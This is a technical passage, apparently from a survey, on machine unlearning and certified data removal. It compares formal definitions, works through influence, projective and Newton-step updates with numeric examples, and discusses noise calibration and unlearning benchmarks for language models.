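Differentially private training also satisfies the definition, since the removal mechanism M can then return the model unchanged. However, Guo and colleagues observe that most private models lose significant accuracy even when ε is large.

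Certified removal does not require privacy, however. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training records and gives a new case the label of the closest one. Publishing the classifier publishes those records, so it is not private for any ε. But deleting one stored record takes constant time and leaves exactly the classifier that the remaining records would have produced, so it satisfies certified removal with ε = 0. This is possible because M is given the record to remove, whereas a private algorithm has to protect every record in advance.

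### Why close parameters are not enough

Guo and colleagues use a small regression problem to show why it is not enough to require that the updated parameters lie close to the retrained ones. The training set has ten records. Record i has a 1 in position i of its features, zeros elsewhere, and the answer i. The model is linear, trained with squared error and the penalty term from the first section, with λ = 0.1. Each weight depends on a single record. Weight i minimises (wᵢ − i)² + 0.5wᵢ², which gives wᵢ = 0.667i, so w₇ is 4.67.

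Retraining without record 7 leaves only the penalty acting on w₇, so w₇ becomes exactly zero, and each other weight wᵢ becomes 0.690i. A faster procedure might get those nine weights exactly right but only shrink w₇ by a factor of a thousand, to 0.00467. The resulting weight vector would differ from the retrained one by less than 0.04% of the retrained vector's length, and the two models would make identical predictions on all the remaining records.

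Anyone who knows the shrinking factor and λ can still recover the deleted answer, 7, by multiplying 0.00467 by 1,500. The procedure fails for every ε and every δ below 1, because the set T of models in which w₇ is not zero has probability 1 after the fast deletion and 0 after retraining.

Gaussian noise can hide the remaining distance of 0.00467 between the weights after deletion and the weights after retraining. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.028 to every weight in both cases satisfies ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001 by the exact Gaussian condition. This noise is tiny compared with weights of up to 6.9. A small distance in parameters reduces the noise needed, but it guarantees nothing without the noise.

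### What the output has to resemble

Guo and colleagues compare M's output with A(R), so an approximate update is possible only if A is random. If A is deterministic, retraining always gives the same model w_R. Every other model has probability zero under the reference distribution, so M may return a model other than w_R with probability at most δ. M must therefore reproduce w_R exactly almost every time, which usually means retraining. Randomising training avoids this but makes the model less accurate, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

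Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, avoid this by comparing two runs of the removal mechanism M. In one, M receives the model trained on D and a request to delete U. In the other, it receives the model trained on R and an empty request. M adds noise in both runs, so A needs none. M also uses only the model, the records in U and a small summary of D saved during training, such as an average, rather than the full dataset. They use the definition to study deletion capacity, the number of records a method can delete before its test error passes a set limit.

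The change of reference weakens the guarantee in one respect, because an observer may learn that a deletion took place, although not what it removed. A developer who has received no deletion requests will probably publish A(R) without noise, and an observer can tell a model with noise from one without. The variant of deletion-compliance that Garg and colleagues suggest also allows this, because it lets a collector keep a record that it deleted something.

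Neel and colleagues instead add noise through a publishing function f, which turns an internal model into the one that the public sees, usually by adding Gaussian noise. Their definition covers a sequence of requests, which may add records as well as delete them. After every step, f(M(…)) must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from f(A(Dᵢ)), where Dᵢ is the dataset at that point. The condition applies to each step's output separately and assumes that the sequence of requests is fixed in advance. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that methods with such guarantees can fail when people choose their requests after seeing earlier models.

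*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the loosest version, which requires only that there exist some "certifying algorithm" that receives R alone and whose output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from M's. Nobody has to run this algorithm or know how to. Taking A as the certifying algorithm gives the definition of Guo and colleagues, and taking M with an empty request gives that of Sekhari and colleagues. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) objects that the certifying algorithm may not be the original training algorithm, so its model might differ greatly from a retrained one.

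The last two definitions are similar. If M meets the loose one at (ε, δ) and accepts empty requests, it also meets the condition of Sekhari and colleagues, with a larger error. M's output after deleting U from D is within (ε, δ) of the certifying algorithm's output on R, and so is M's output on R with nothing to delete. These two outputs of M are therefore within (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) of each other. The more important difference is between these two definitions and the one that compares M with the developer's own training algorithm.

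| Definition | Reference distribution | What M receives | Does a constant model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues | A(R), exactly | D, the model with its metadata, one record | only if retraining also gives it |
| Guo and colleagues | A(R) | D, the model, one record | only if retraining also gives it |
| Neel and colleagues | published form of A(R) | current dataset, previous model, one addition or deletion | yes, if f is constant |
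| Sekhari and colleagues | M run on A(R) with an empty request | the model, U, a small summary of D | yes |
| Koloskova and colleagues | any algorithm that receives only R | D, the model, U | yes |

### Useless models that pass

The last column shows the main weakness of the looser references. If M ignores its inputs and always returns a model whose parameters are all zero, a certifying algorithm that does the same gives ε = δ = 0. M then counts as a perfect unlearning algorithm under the definition, even though the model it returns is useless.

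Under the definition of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy carries over from the learning algorithm A to the removal mechanism M. If retraining with A has a 1% chance of producing a model too inaccurate to use, then at ε = 1 the chance that M produces one is at most about 2.7%, plus δ.

*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* points out that enough noise turns any training algorithm into a certified one. The simplest way, which Koloskova and colleagues describe as a baseline, is to shrink the trained model's parameter vector, if necessary, to length at most C and then add Gaussian noise. Before the noise is added, any two such models are at most 2C apart, so the sensitivity is 2C. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001, the classical formula gives a standard deviation of about 17C per parameter. With only 100 parameters, the noise vector is about 174 times as long as the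 longest permitted parameter vector.

Researchers who use the looser references therefore add a separate accuracy requirement. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* requires the output to be close to the exact minimum of the loss on R. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, require that M, given a model and an empty request, return something close to that model with high probability. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, require accuracy in the reference run as well as after a deletion. They argue that if only the model released after a deletion has to be accurate, the best procedure goes against the spirit of unlearning.

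Even when both runs are accurate, a large ε permits odd results. Regehr and colleagues prove that their own algorithm satisfies the definition with δ = 0. With probability η, it returns a random point from a wide ball around the retrained solution. Otherwise, it returns a point from a narrow ball around the solution for the full dataset, including the deleted records. In the reference run, the narrow ball is around the retrained solution instead. The guarantee holds because the wide ball covers every place the full-data solution could be, so the reference run also occasionally returns a point near that solution.

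For a model with one parameter and ε = 8, their formulas give η ≈ 0.003, so in 99.7% of deletions the algorithm returns a model close to the one trained with the deleted records. The narrow ball's radius is about 14% of r, slightly more than the furthest the permitted deletions could move the solution. With 100 parameters and the same ε, η is practically 1, and the algorithm almost always samples around the retrained solution. The loophole exists only when ε is large compared with the number of parameters, so it matters little for big models.

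### No useful method is certified for every training algorithm

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that a removal method that works on any model, however it was trained, gains nothing from the trained model. The result uses the loose definition and holds for any measure of closeness, including (ε, δ)-indistinguishability.

Suppose that M is certified for every training algorithm. Let A be any training algorithm and z any record not in D. Let B be the algorithm that returns a model with all parameters zero if its data contain z, and otherwise does exactly what A does. M must be certified for B too, so B has a certifying algorithm that sees only the retain set.

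1. Train B on D and delete U. Since z is not in D, M receives the ordinary model A(D).
2. Train B on D with z added, and delete U together with z. Now M receives the blank model.

Both deletions leave the same retain set R, so both outputs must be close to the certifying algorithm's output on R, and hence to each other. M's output therefore has nearly the same distribution whether M starts from the trained model or from a blank one. If "close" means ε-indistinguishable, the two distributions are 2ε-indistinguishable.

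A method of this kind could still return a good model, but only by using the data in R to rebuild it. Gunn calls such methods "re-training in disguise" and warns against treating a certificate as a privacy guarantee without analysing accuracy. The proposition applies to Koloskova and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which places no restriction on A, but not to Guo and colleagues' mechanism, whose proof covers only algorithms that minimise a particular kind of loss.

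Gunn argues that every useful proof needs an assumption about how the developer trained the model. Excluding B because nobody would train with an algorithm that returns a blank model whenever the data includes one particular record is such an assumption. The conclusion also weakens as ε grows. At ε = 8, the two outputs need only be within 16 of each other, which is hardly a restriction.

### What the public sees and what the server keeps

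In Neel and colleagues' scheme, the server can keep a copy of the model from before it adds noise and start the next deletion from that copy. This reduces computation because the model without noise is closer to the new solution than the noisy one is. The saved copy is a secret state, which is information that the system keeps for later deletions and that need not itself satisfy the guarantee.

In the ten-record example, the public would receive w₇ with noise, while the server kept the clean value 0.00467. The published model would satisfy the definition, but an employee, a thief or a court with access to the server could still compute the deleted answer from the clean value.

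Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm perfect if it meets the same condition when each update starts from the published model, so the server needs no secret state. Perfect unlearning differs from exact deletion because ε and δ can be positive. It takes more computation, since each update must first undo the effect of the previous noise. Their algorithms achieve it when the loss is strongly convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. For losses that are only convex, their techniques do not seem to achieve it at useful settings. Neel and colleagues describe all earlier work as perfect in this sense.

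*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls an algorithm partially certified if each deletion starts from the unpublished, and therefore uncertified, result of the last one. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, reject such algorithms. Their definition rules out secret states and publishing functions, and it compares against a mechanism that saw neither the deleted record nor any later request that the record influenced. This is closer to deletion-compliance, which covers the collector's whole memory, but it still applies only to the learning system.

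### Other measures of closeness

Many proofs use the Rényi divergence, which averages the ratio of two probabilities after raising it to a power α > 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( E_Q[(P/Q)^α] ) / (α − 1).

A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs that are much likelier under P than under Q. M satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning if this divergence from the reference distribution is at most ε. Radić and colleagues require this bound in both directions. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, state that (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning implies the usual form of unlearning with parameters (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ). With α = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the resulting ε is about 0.58.

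The divergence is convenient for Gaussian noise. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres Δ apart have a divergence of αΔ²/(2σ²). Converting this and choosing the best α gives the bound that Neel and colleagues use,

ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ)·√(2 ln(1/δ)).

With σ = 5.9Δ and δ = 0.0001, this comes to about 0.74, while the exact Gaussian condition gives 0.5 for the same noise, so the more convenient calculation is somewhat less precise. When both distributions are Gaussian, the ratio Δ/σ alone determines the smallest possible δ for every ε. Koloskova and colleagues use that exact relation for one of their two methods.

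Other variants restrict the observer. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) defines unlearning as a game borrowed from cryptography, in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model. Hsu and colleagues describe a weaker certificate that compares only chosen measurements, such as the model's accuracy or the success of a particular attack. In the ten-record example, measuring accuracy on the remaining records would show no difference between the fast deletion and retraining, although w₇ reveals the deleted record.

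Deletion-compliance measures closeness by statistical distance. To convert, let p and q be the probabilities of one event under the two distributions, with p the larger. With δ = 0, the definition gives p ≤ e^ε·q, and for the opposite event 1 − q ≤ e^ε·(1 − p). The gap is widest when both hold with equality, which gives

p − q = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, the worst mechanism that the definition permits has a distance of 0.46, with p = 0.73 and q = 0.27, which is far from the negligible error that Garg and colleagues require. Gaussian noise tuned to ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 gives a smaller distance of about 0.12, but that is still not negligible. Even ε = 0.01 allows a distance of 0.005. A distance of 2^−128 would require an ε of about 2^−127, which in practice means exact deletion.

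### What certified removal forbids, permits and ignores

For the definition of Guo and colleagues, in practical terms:

- It forbids leaving the model as it was, unless training was private enough to cover the request. It also forbids shortcuts that work for typical records and fail for unusual ones.
- It permits the developer to keep the deleted record in a database, and M's inputs include the whole dataset. It also permits the model to retain anything that the other records teach, such as the general link between genes and warfarin dose. It sets no upper limit on ε.
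- It ignores copies of the model that people downloaded before the request, and what they can learn by comparing versions. If a published total falls from 500 to 430 after one exact deletion, anyone who saw both totals knows that the deleted number was 70, even though ε = 0.

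## Approximate deletion without a certificate

Researchers use "approximate deletion" in two senses. The last section used it for methods with a proof that the output distribution is close to the reference. Other work uses it for methods whose updated parameters are close to those that retraining would have produced, with no proof of what an observer could still learn from the difference. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) defines approximate unlearning through distributions, but reports that most current work relies on experiments instead of proofs to show that methods meet this definition.

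The main example of a method that aims to land near the retrained parameters comes from Izzo and colleagues. They study linear regression, where retraining has an exact formula, so one can calculate how far each shortcut's result is from the retrained model. Their loss is the sum of ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² over the records plus (λ/2)‖w‖², a penalty that does not scale with n. The developer must delete m records in a single batch, where m is much smaller than d and d is much smaller than n. Only computation after the request counts, not anything the developer could have prepared earlier. Below, w_D is the model trained on D and w_R is the model retrained on R.

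### The influence update

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Suppose every record has weight 1 in the loss, and lower one record's weight very slightly. The minimiser shifts, and calculus gives the rate of the shift. The influence update assumes that this rate holds all the way down to weight 0. It returns

w_inf = w_D + H_D⁻¹ g

where H_D is the Hessian of the loss on all of D and g is the sum of the deleted records' gradients at w_D. If the developer has already inverted the Hessian, the update needs little more than one matrix-vector product, about d² operations.

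The weakness is that H_D still includes the deleted records' curvature. Replacing H_D with H_R, the Hessian on the retain set, gives a Newton step. In linear regression that step is exact, but it takes about md² operations. Guo and colleagues built their certificate on this step, as the next section explains.

### A regression by hand

A small example has four records with t = −1, 0, 1, 2 and answers y = −1, 0, 1, 12. The model is a straight line with no penalty, so w = (intercept, slope) and each record has features x = (1, t). The first three records lie exactly on y = t, so retraining without the fourth gives w_R = (0, 1). Fitting all four gives w_D = (1, 4), so a perfect deletion would change the parameters by (−1, −3).

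The Hessian on all four records has rows (4, 2) and (2, 6), and its inverse has rows (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2). The trained line predicts 9 for the fourth record, which is 3 too low, so g = −3 · (1, 2) = (−3, −6). Multiplying g by the inverse gives a step of (−0.3, −0.9). The influence update therefore returns (0.7, 3.1), which is exactly 30% of the way from the trained parameters to the retrained ones.

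That 30% comes from the record's leverage, h = x·H_D⁻¹x, which is 0.7 here. Leverage measures how much the model's prediction for a record changes when that record's own answer changes. If the answer 12 rose by 1, the line's prediction at t = 2 would rise by 0.7. For one record in linear regression, the influence step is always 1 − h times the correct step. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes dividing each record's step by 1 − h, which adds almost no computation.

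### The projective residual update

Izzo and colleagues wanted an update whose running time grows only linearly with d, the number of parameters, since just writing down the new parameters takes d operations. Their method, the projective residual update, first computes what the retrained model would predict for the deleted records, without actually retraining it.

If we replace the fourth record's answer, 12, with w_R's prediction for it, training gives w_R again, because w_R fits the altered record perfectly and is already the best fit to the others. So w_D and w_R come from datasets that differ only in that answer, and the record's leverage, h, tells us how much changing its answer changes the model's prediction for it. If r is the trained model's error on the record and r′ the retrained model's error, then r′ = r + h·r′. With r = 3 and h = 0.7, r′ is 10, so the retrained model must predict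 12 − 10 = 2, which matches the line y = t at t = 2.

For several deleted records, the same argument uses the hat matrix. This is an n × n table whose entry hᵢⱼ is the rise in the prediction for record i when the answer of record j rises by 1. The errors satisfy

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ r′ⱼ

where j runs over the deleted records. That is m equations in m unknowns, which take about m³ operations to solve. (Anyone implementing this should start from the equation. The pseudocode in the paper divides the off-diagonal terms by 1 − hⱼⱼ, where the derivation needs 1 − hᵢᵢ.)

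The method then pairs each deleted record's features with its predicted answer to make a synthetic point, and moves w_D the shortest distance needed to fit all the synthetic points. In the example, this move is a multiple of the record's features (1, 2). It takes w_D from (1, 4) to (−0.4, 1.2) and lowers the prediction at t = 2 from 9 to 2. The distance to w_R was 3.16 before the deletion, 2.21 after the influence update and 0.45 after the projective update.

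By the paper's general result, Theorem 1, the update equals the projection of the correct step, w_R − w_D, onto the span of the deleted records' feature vectors (all the vectors one can build by scaling and adding them). The gradient of the squared error at a point is a multiple of that point's feature vector, so no other method that takes gradient steps only on points with those feature vectors can get closer to w_R, whatever answers it attaches to them.

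The correct step usually lies partly outside that span, because it is a combination of the deleted feature vectors multiplied by the inverse Hessian H_R⁻¹, which changes its direction. In the example, the direction changed only slightly, from (1, 2) to (1, 3), so the projection captured most of the step. With 1,500 parameters and five deleted records, the span has at most five dimensions, and most of the step lies outside it.

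The projection also weakens privacy. When m = 1, the difference between the old and new models is an exact multiple of the deleted person's features. Anyone who saw both models in the example could subtract them, get (−1.4, −2.8), and conclude that t = 2. Retraining gives a difference of (−1, −3), which reveals t only to someone who also knows H_R.

### What the speed figures measure

The whole projective update takes about m²d operations, against d² for the influence update and md² for exact deletion by the Newton step. At d = 3,000 and n = 30,000, Izzo and colleagues found that the projective update deleted one record more than 3,000 times faster than exact deletion, and the influence update about 360 times faster. The projective update's speed advantage over the influence update shrinks as m grows, and at m = 50 the projective update was slower.

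The exact method took only 2.25 seconds, however, so the saving at that size is about two seconds. Izzo and colleagues present the experiments as a check on their theory, not a demonstration of practical use. The m²d figure also depends on storing the hat matrix, which at n = 30,000 has 900 million entries and takes about 7 gigabytes in double precision. Computing the needed entries on request would again take time that grows with d². Every deletion also changes the matrix, and Izzo and colleagues leave repeated requests to future work.

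For logistic regression, the method projects the Newton step, which is already an approximation for that model. For neural networks, Izzo and colleagues suggest keeping every layer but the last fixed. *Machine Unlearning Method Based On Projection Residual* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a text classifier. With this approach, the earlier layers keep whatever they learned from the deleted records.

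### Why influence updates fail on outliers

Multiplying the fourth record's features and answer by 10 has the same effect under squared error as including a hundred copies of the record. The trained slope rises to 5.27 and the leverage to 0.996, so the influence update covers only 0.4% of the correct step. It moves the slope to 5.25, whereas retraining would give 1. The projective update still leaves 14% of the distance to the retrained model, as it did before the scaling.

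By Theorem 5, the influence update approaches w_D as the scale of the deleted record grows, which amounts to no deletion. The correct step meanwhile approaches a fixed size. The update fails because a large record dominates the full Hessian, and dividing by that Hessian shrinks the step to almost nothing. It therefore leaves in place the records that most distort a model.

The problem also occurs with less extreme records. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data for logistic regression models on image, email and audio data, and found that influence functions typically underestimated the effect. The rescaled version closely matched retraining. The plain version was accurate only when records far outnumbered parameters or the penalty was strong, both of which keep leverage low.

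### The feature injection test

Distance between parameters can miss the thing that a person who asks for deletion cares about. Izzo and colleagues imagine a user who belongs to a small minority in the data and wants the model to lose what it learned about that group in particular. Their feature injection test plants such a lesson and checks whether it survives:

1. Add one feature to the data. It is zero for every record except the ones to be deleted, and for those it predicts the answer perfectly.
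2. Train the model and note the weight it puts on the new feature.
3. Run the deletion and divide the weight that remains by the original weight.

As with w₇ in the ten-record example of the last section, retraining with any positive penalty sets this weight to exactly zero. A score of 0 therefore matches retraining on this feature and a score of 1 means that the deletion removed none of the weight. (*Feature injection* has since acquired another meaning. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) uses it for adding a retrained model's features to an unlearned one.)

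The table gives average results on synthetic data with d = 1,500 and m = 100. The distance rows show the remaining fraction of the original distance to w_R.

| What the test measures | Influence update | Projective update |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left, typical records | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Distance left, deleted records scaled up 10 times | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Distance left, deleted records scaled up 100 times | 0.99 | 0.88 |
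| Injected weight left, 25% of features non-zero | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Injected weight left, 10% non-zero | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Injected weight left, 5% non-zero | 0.98 | 0.00 |

On typical records, the influence update comes far closer to retraining than the projective update, which barely changes the model. On sparse data, the projective update removes the planted weight, while the influence update leaves nearly all of it. In one setting with 50 deleted records, the influence update more than doubled that weight on average.

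The influence update fails because only the deleted records carry the injected feature. Training brings the sum of their gradients on that feature's weight close to zero, leaving only enough to offset the small penalty, so the update barely changes the weight.

The score of 0.00 depends on a deleted group that has more records than the number of features it uses. In the sparse experiments, the deleted records all have their non-zero values in the same places. At 5%, that is about 75 features plus the injected one, and a hundred records are enough to span all 76 dimensions, so the projection contains the whole correction. With a smaller number of records, m, the projection should capture about m/76 of the planted weight on average. That would leave 34% for 50 records and 93% for five, and Izzo and colleagues measured 35% and 93%. By the same arithmetic, deleting one person's single record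 would leave about 99%.

The two measures also disagreed on real data, 2,100 Yelp reviews by 200 users. The influence update came closer to the retrained model in distance, while the projective update removed the injected signal much better for larger groups. An update can therefore come close to the retrained model overall and still leave one revealing weight almost unchanged. Passing the injection test is no safer a guide in general, because the test checks only a single planted trace. The projective update gives the deleted records exactly the predictions that retraining would give them, even when 88% of the distance remains.

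### What a certificate would add

Turning an update of this kind into certified removal requires proving a limit on how far the updated parameters can be from w_R, for every dataset and record the guarantee covers, and adding Gaussian noise scaled to that limit, as in the ten-record example.

For the influence update, Theorem 5 means that any useful limit must restrict how large a record can be. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than 1 and that the penalty stays fixed during the deletion at its value in the first section, where λ = 0.1 and there are a thousand records. No leverage can then exceed 1/101, so after one record is deleted, the remaining error is at most 1% of the correct step. The first section's shift of 0.02 shrinks to 0.0002, and the noise needed for the same ε and δ falls from 0.12 per parameter to about 0.0012. This reduction depends on both the accuracy of the update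 and the strength of the penalty. The projective update would reduce the noise much less. If 88% of the distance remains, the noise must be 88% of what would hide the records with no update.

The hard part is proving a limit on the error. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives error rates for logistic regression on random Gaussian features. When the number of parameters d is much larger than the number of deletions m, the influence update's typical error is about √(d/m) times that of the Newton step, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters and one deletion, it is about ten times as large. These rates hold with high probability over random data and leave out the constants, so a developer couldn't use them to set the noise. Other work does derive a guarantee from an error bound. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*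 (2026), for example, bounds the error of a Hessian-based update for models that learn a series of tasks and uses the bound to prove (ε, δ)-certified unlearning.

### Neural networks and language models

A deep network has no hat matrix, but it is still possible to predict the retrained model's outputs and fit to them. Georgiev and colleagues do this with image classifiers, though without a proof. Many other methods for neural networks raise the loss on the forget set with no way to tell when to stop, because the loss that a retrained model would have on those records is unknown. Using the true outputs of retrained models as targets, Georgiev and colleagues closely matched those models with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Predicted targets worked nearly as well. The 5% excludes building the predictor, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets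 of the data. A predictor that took less computation to build worked less well.

Most unlearning methods for language models also lack formal guarantees. *SoK* (2026), a survey, counts 98 papers on approximate unlearning without formal guarantees, 14 with guarantees for convex losses and 11 with guarantees for non-convex ones. It concentrates on methods that scale to large models, so it probably undercounts the papers on convex losses. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that no existing method gives guarantees for language models with billions of parameters.

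McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) introduced K-FADE, a close relative of the influence update, in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. It takes a few steps that raise the loss on the forget set, each scaled by an approximate inverse Hessian computed from retain data only. They state that it has no formal guarantee. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and must then forget some of them. The benchmark's main score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and a value near 1 means that the test found no difference. After forgetting 5% of the authors, K-FADE scored 0.87, against 0.63 for SimNPO, a strong competitor. Despite the high score, a single question was enough to distinguish the K-FADE model from the retrained one. When asked which genre one forgotten author wrote in, the retrained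 model fluently gave a wrong genre, while the K-FADE model produced a run of broken, repeated names.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, scored eleven methods on TOFU for forgetting, retained ability, resistance to attacks that detect the deletion, and evidence that the provider could show the user. No method passed on all four. Their remedy improves the scores by drafting each answer with the original model and rejecting drafts that resemble the forgotten data. This would not satisfy deletion-compliance, because the data collector's memory still holds a model trained on the deleted records.

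## Removal by a Newton step

To turn the Newton step into certified removal, Guo and colleagues first proved a limit on what it leaves behind, for linear models with a convex loss and the λ penalty, such as logistic regression. They then used random noise to hide whatever the step misses. Their procedure works like this:

1. In training, draw a random vector b whose d entries are independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ, and minimise L(w; D) + b·w instead of L(w; D).
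2. When someone asks for deletion, take one Newton step from the current model towards the minimiser on the retain set R.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the gradient residual that the step leaves, and add it to a running total β.
4. If β is within the removal budget, which is σε/c with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)), publish the new model. Otherwise retrain on R with a fresh b and set β back to zero.

The term b·w tilts the loss in a random direction, so training ends slightly away from the ordinary minimiser. Retraining would also tilt the loss at random, which gives the reference distribution the spread that an approximate update needs.

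### What the step leaves behind

At the trained model w*, the gradient over R is −Δ, where Δ = ∇ℓ(w*·x, y) + λw* is the deleted record's own contribution. The Newton step assumes that the loss over R is exactly quadratic and jumps to the point where its gradient would be zero:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

where H is the Hessian over R at w*. The vector b appears in neither H nor Δ, so the developer can destroy it after training. The developer should do so, because anyone who holds b, R and w⁻ can calculate the residual exactly.

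Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the residual. Write s for the step H⁻¹Δ.

1. If the Hessian were constant, moving by s would change the gradient by Hs = Δ and cancel −Δ exactly. This is what happens in linear regression.
2. In general, the Hessian changes along the way. If H̄ is its average along the path, the residual is (H̄ − H)s.
3. Each record adds ℓ″(w·x, y)·xxᵀ to the Hessian. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than 1 and that ℓ″ changes by at most γ when w·x changes by 1. Then each record's part changes by at most γ‖s‖ along the path, and the whole Hessian by at most γ(n − 1)‖s‖.
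4. The residual is therefore no longer than γ(n − 1)‖s‖².
5. If no record's loss gradient is longer than C, then ‖w*‖ ≤ C/λ, because at the minimum λnw* balances the sum of n such gradients. So ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2C. The loss over R curves by at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, so ‖s‖ ≤ 2C/(λ(n − 1)).

Combining steps 4 and 5 gives

residual ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)).

For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With n = 10,001 and λ = 0.01, the step is at most 0.02 long and the residual is at most 1. The table shows the effect of λ for one removal at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. At these settings c is about 4.4, and σ must be c times the bound on the residual. The last column, σ/(λn), is the most that this noise can typically move each weight.

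| λ | Bound on the residual | Noise σ | Largest typical shift per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.044 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 440 | 44 |

These bounds are loose. If the developer kept the old model, the residual would be −Δ, whose norm is at most 2. The proven bound is half of that at λ = 0.01 and fifty times that at λ = 0.001. Two easy improvements would together cut the proven bound about fivefold. The first uses the Hessian's average drift from H, which is half the maximum because the drift is gradual. The second uses the steepest slope of ℓ″ for logistic regression, which is about 0.096, instead of 0.25.

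Residuals add up over successive deletions. After T removals, the current model exactly minimises a loss with an extra linear term, −u·w, where u is the accumulated residual. The next Newton step therefore starts from an exact minimiser, and its residual adds to u. Ten removals done one at a time can leave ten times the residual of a single removal and need ten times the noise, σ ≈ 44 at λ = 0.01. Deleting the ten records as a batch requires only one Hessian inversion, but the residual bound grows with the square of the batch size, so it would be about 100 and σ about 440.

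### How the noise hides the residual

Suppose an observer knows every remaining record, receives a model w, and computes −∇L(w; R). If the developer retrained, the result is b, because retraining makes ∇L(w; R) + b equal to zero. If the developer took a Newton step, the result is b − u. Under strong convexity, each such vector corresponds to exactly one model, so the observer learns nothing more from the model than from the vector. To tell whether the developer retrained, the observer must therefore distinguish a random b from a random b with a small shift. This is the setting of the Gaussian mechanism, with the bound on the residual u as the sensitivity.

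By Theorem 2, whatever the noise distribution, if a shift no longer than the residual bound r changes the density of the noise b by at most a factor of e^ε, then the densities of the two models also differ by at most that factor. Theorem 3 applies this to two kinds of noise. Noise with density proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/r) gives δ = 0, but its average length is d·r/ε. Normal noise with σ = cr/ε gives δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2), and its typical length is c√d·r/ε. For a model with d = 784 weights, r = 1, ε = 1 and c = 4.4, the lengths are 784 and about 123. The exact condition of Balle and Wang would lower σ from 4.4 to about 3.2 for the same δ.

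The shift must also be independent of b. Theorem 2 assumes a residual bound that does not depend on b, and its proof then averages over shifts as if they were independent of b, but a fixed bound alone does not ensure this. For example, in a model with one parameter, an update rule could use b to set the residual u to the smallest value that makes b − u a whole number. The residual would never exceed 1/2 in size, but the observer would always see a whole number, which retraining would produce with probability zero. A Newton step isn't designed to do this, but its residual depends on w*, which depends on b, so a complete proof would have to account for how the residual varies with b.

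Theorem 1 has a smaller gap of this kind because its proof omits the term b·w. Including it raises the limit on ‖Δ‖ from 2C to 2C + ‖b‖/n. With 784 weights and σ = 4.4, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.012. Normal noise has no maximum length, so an exact statement must allow for a small chance of a larger b, which can be included in δ. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) derives a high-probability bound on the residual with the noise term included.

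### A bound measured on the data

The worst case assumes that every record's features have length 1 and point along the step. Real records rarely do, so Guo and colleagues also derive a bound that the developer can compute from the data:

residual ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

where X is the table of the remaining records' features and ‖X‖ is the most that it can stretch a vector of length 1. Suppose the features have length 1 and spread evenly over 100 directions. Then ‖X‖ is about 10, and even with the longest possible step of 0.02 the bound is 0.01 instead of 1. On real data, the measured bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst case, and the true residual was far lower again.

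The measured bound depends on the trained weights, which depend on b, so b can influence whether the model is retrained. Suppose that for one request, 1% of the possible values of b would push β over the budget. The developer then retrains with a fresh b, which has a 1% chance of being one of those values. The mechanism therefore produces models from those values with a probability of about 0.0001, while retraining produces them with a probability of 0.01. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the definition limits the retraining probability to 2.72 × 0.0001 + 0.0001, or about 0.0004, so the guarantee fails for that request. Guo and colleagues do not examine how much β varies with b. If it varies little, the problem affects only the request that exhausts the budget.

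### Digits, scenes and film reviews

The experiments use the measured bound with δ = 0.0001. The MNIST task is to tell images of handwritten 3s from 8s. LSUN has a million photographs of ten kinds of scene. The SST task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task | Retraining | One removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.6 s | 0.04 s | 390 |
| LSUN | 124 s | 0.48 s | 258 |
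| SST | 61.5 s | 0.07 s | about 880 |

For LSUN and SST, large networks trained on public data turn each image or review into a list of features, and the private data train only a linear classifier on top. Removal therefore applies only to the classifier. (When the features also come from private data, Guo and colleagues train the feature network with differential privacy.)

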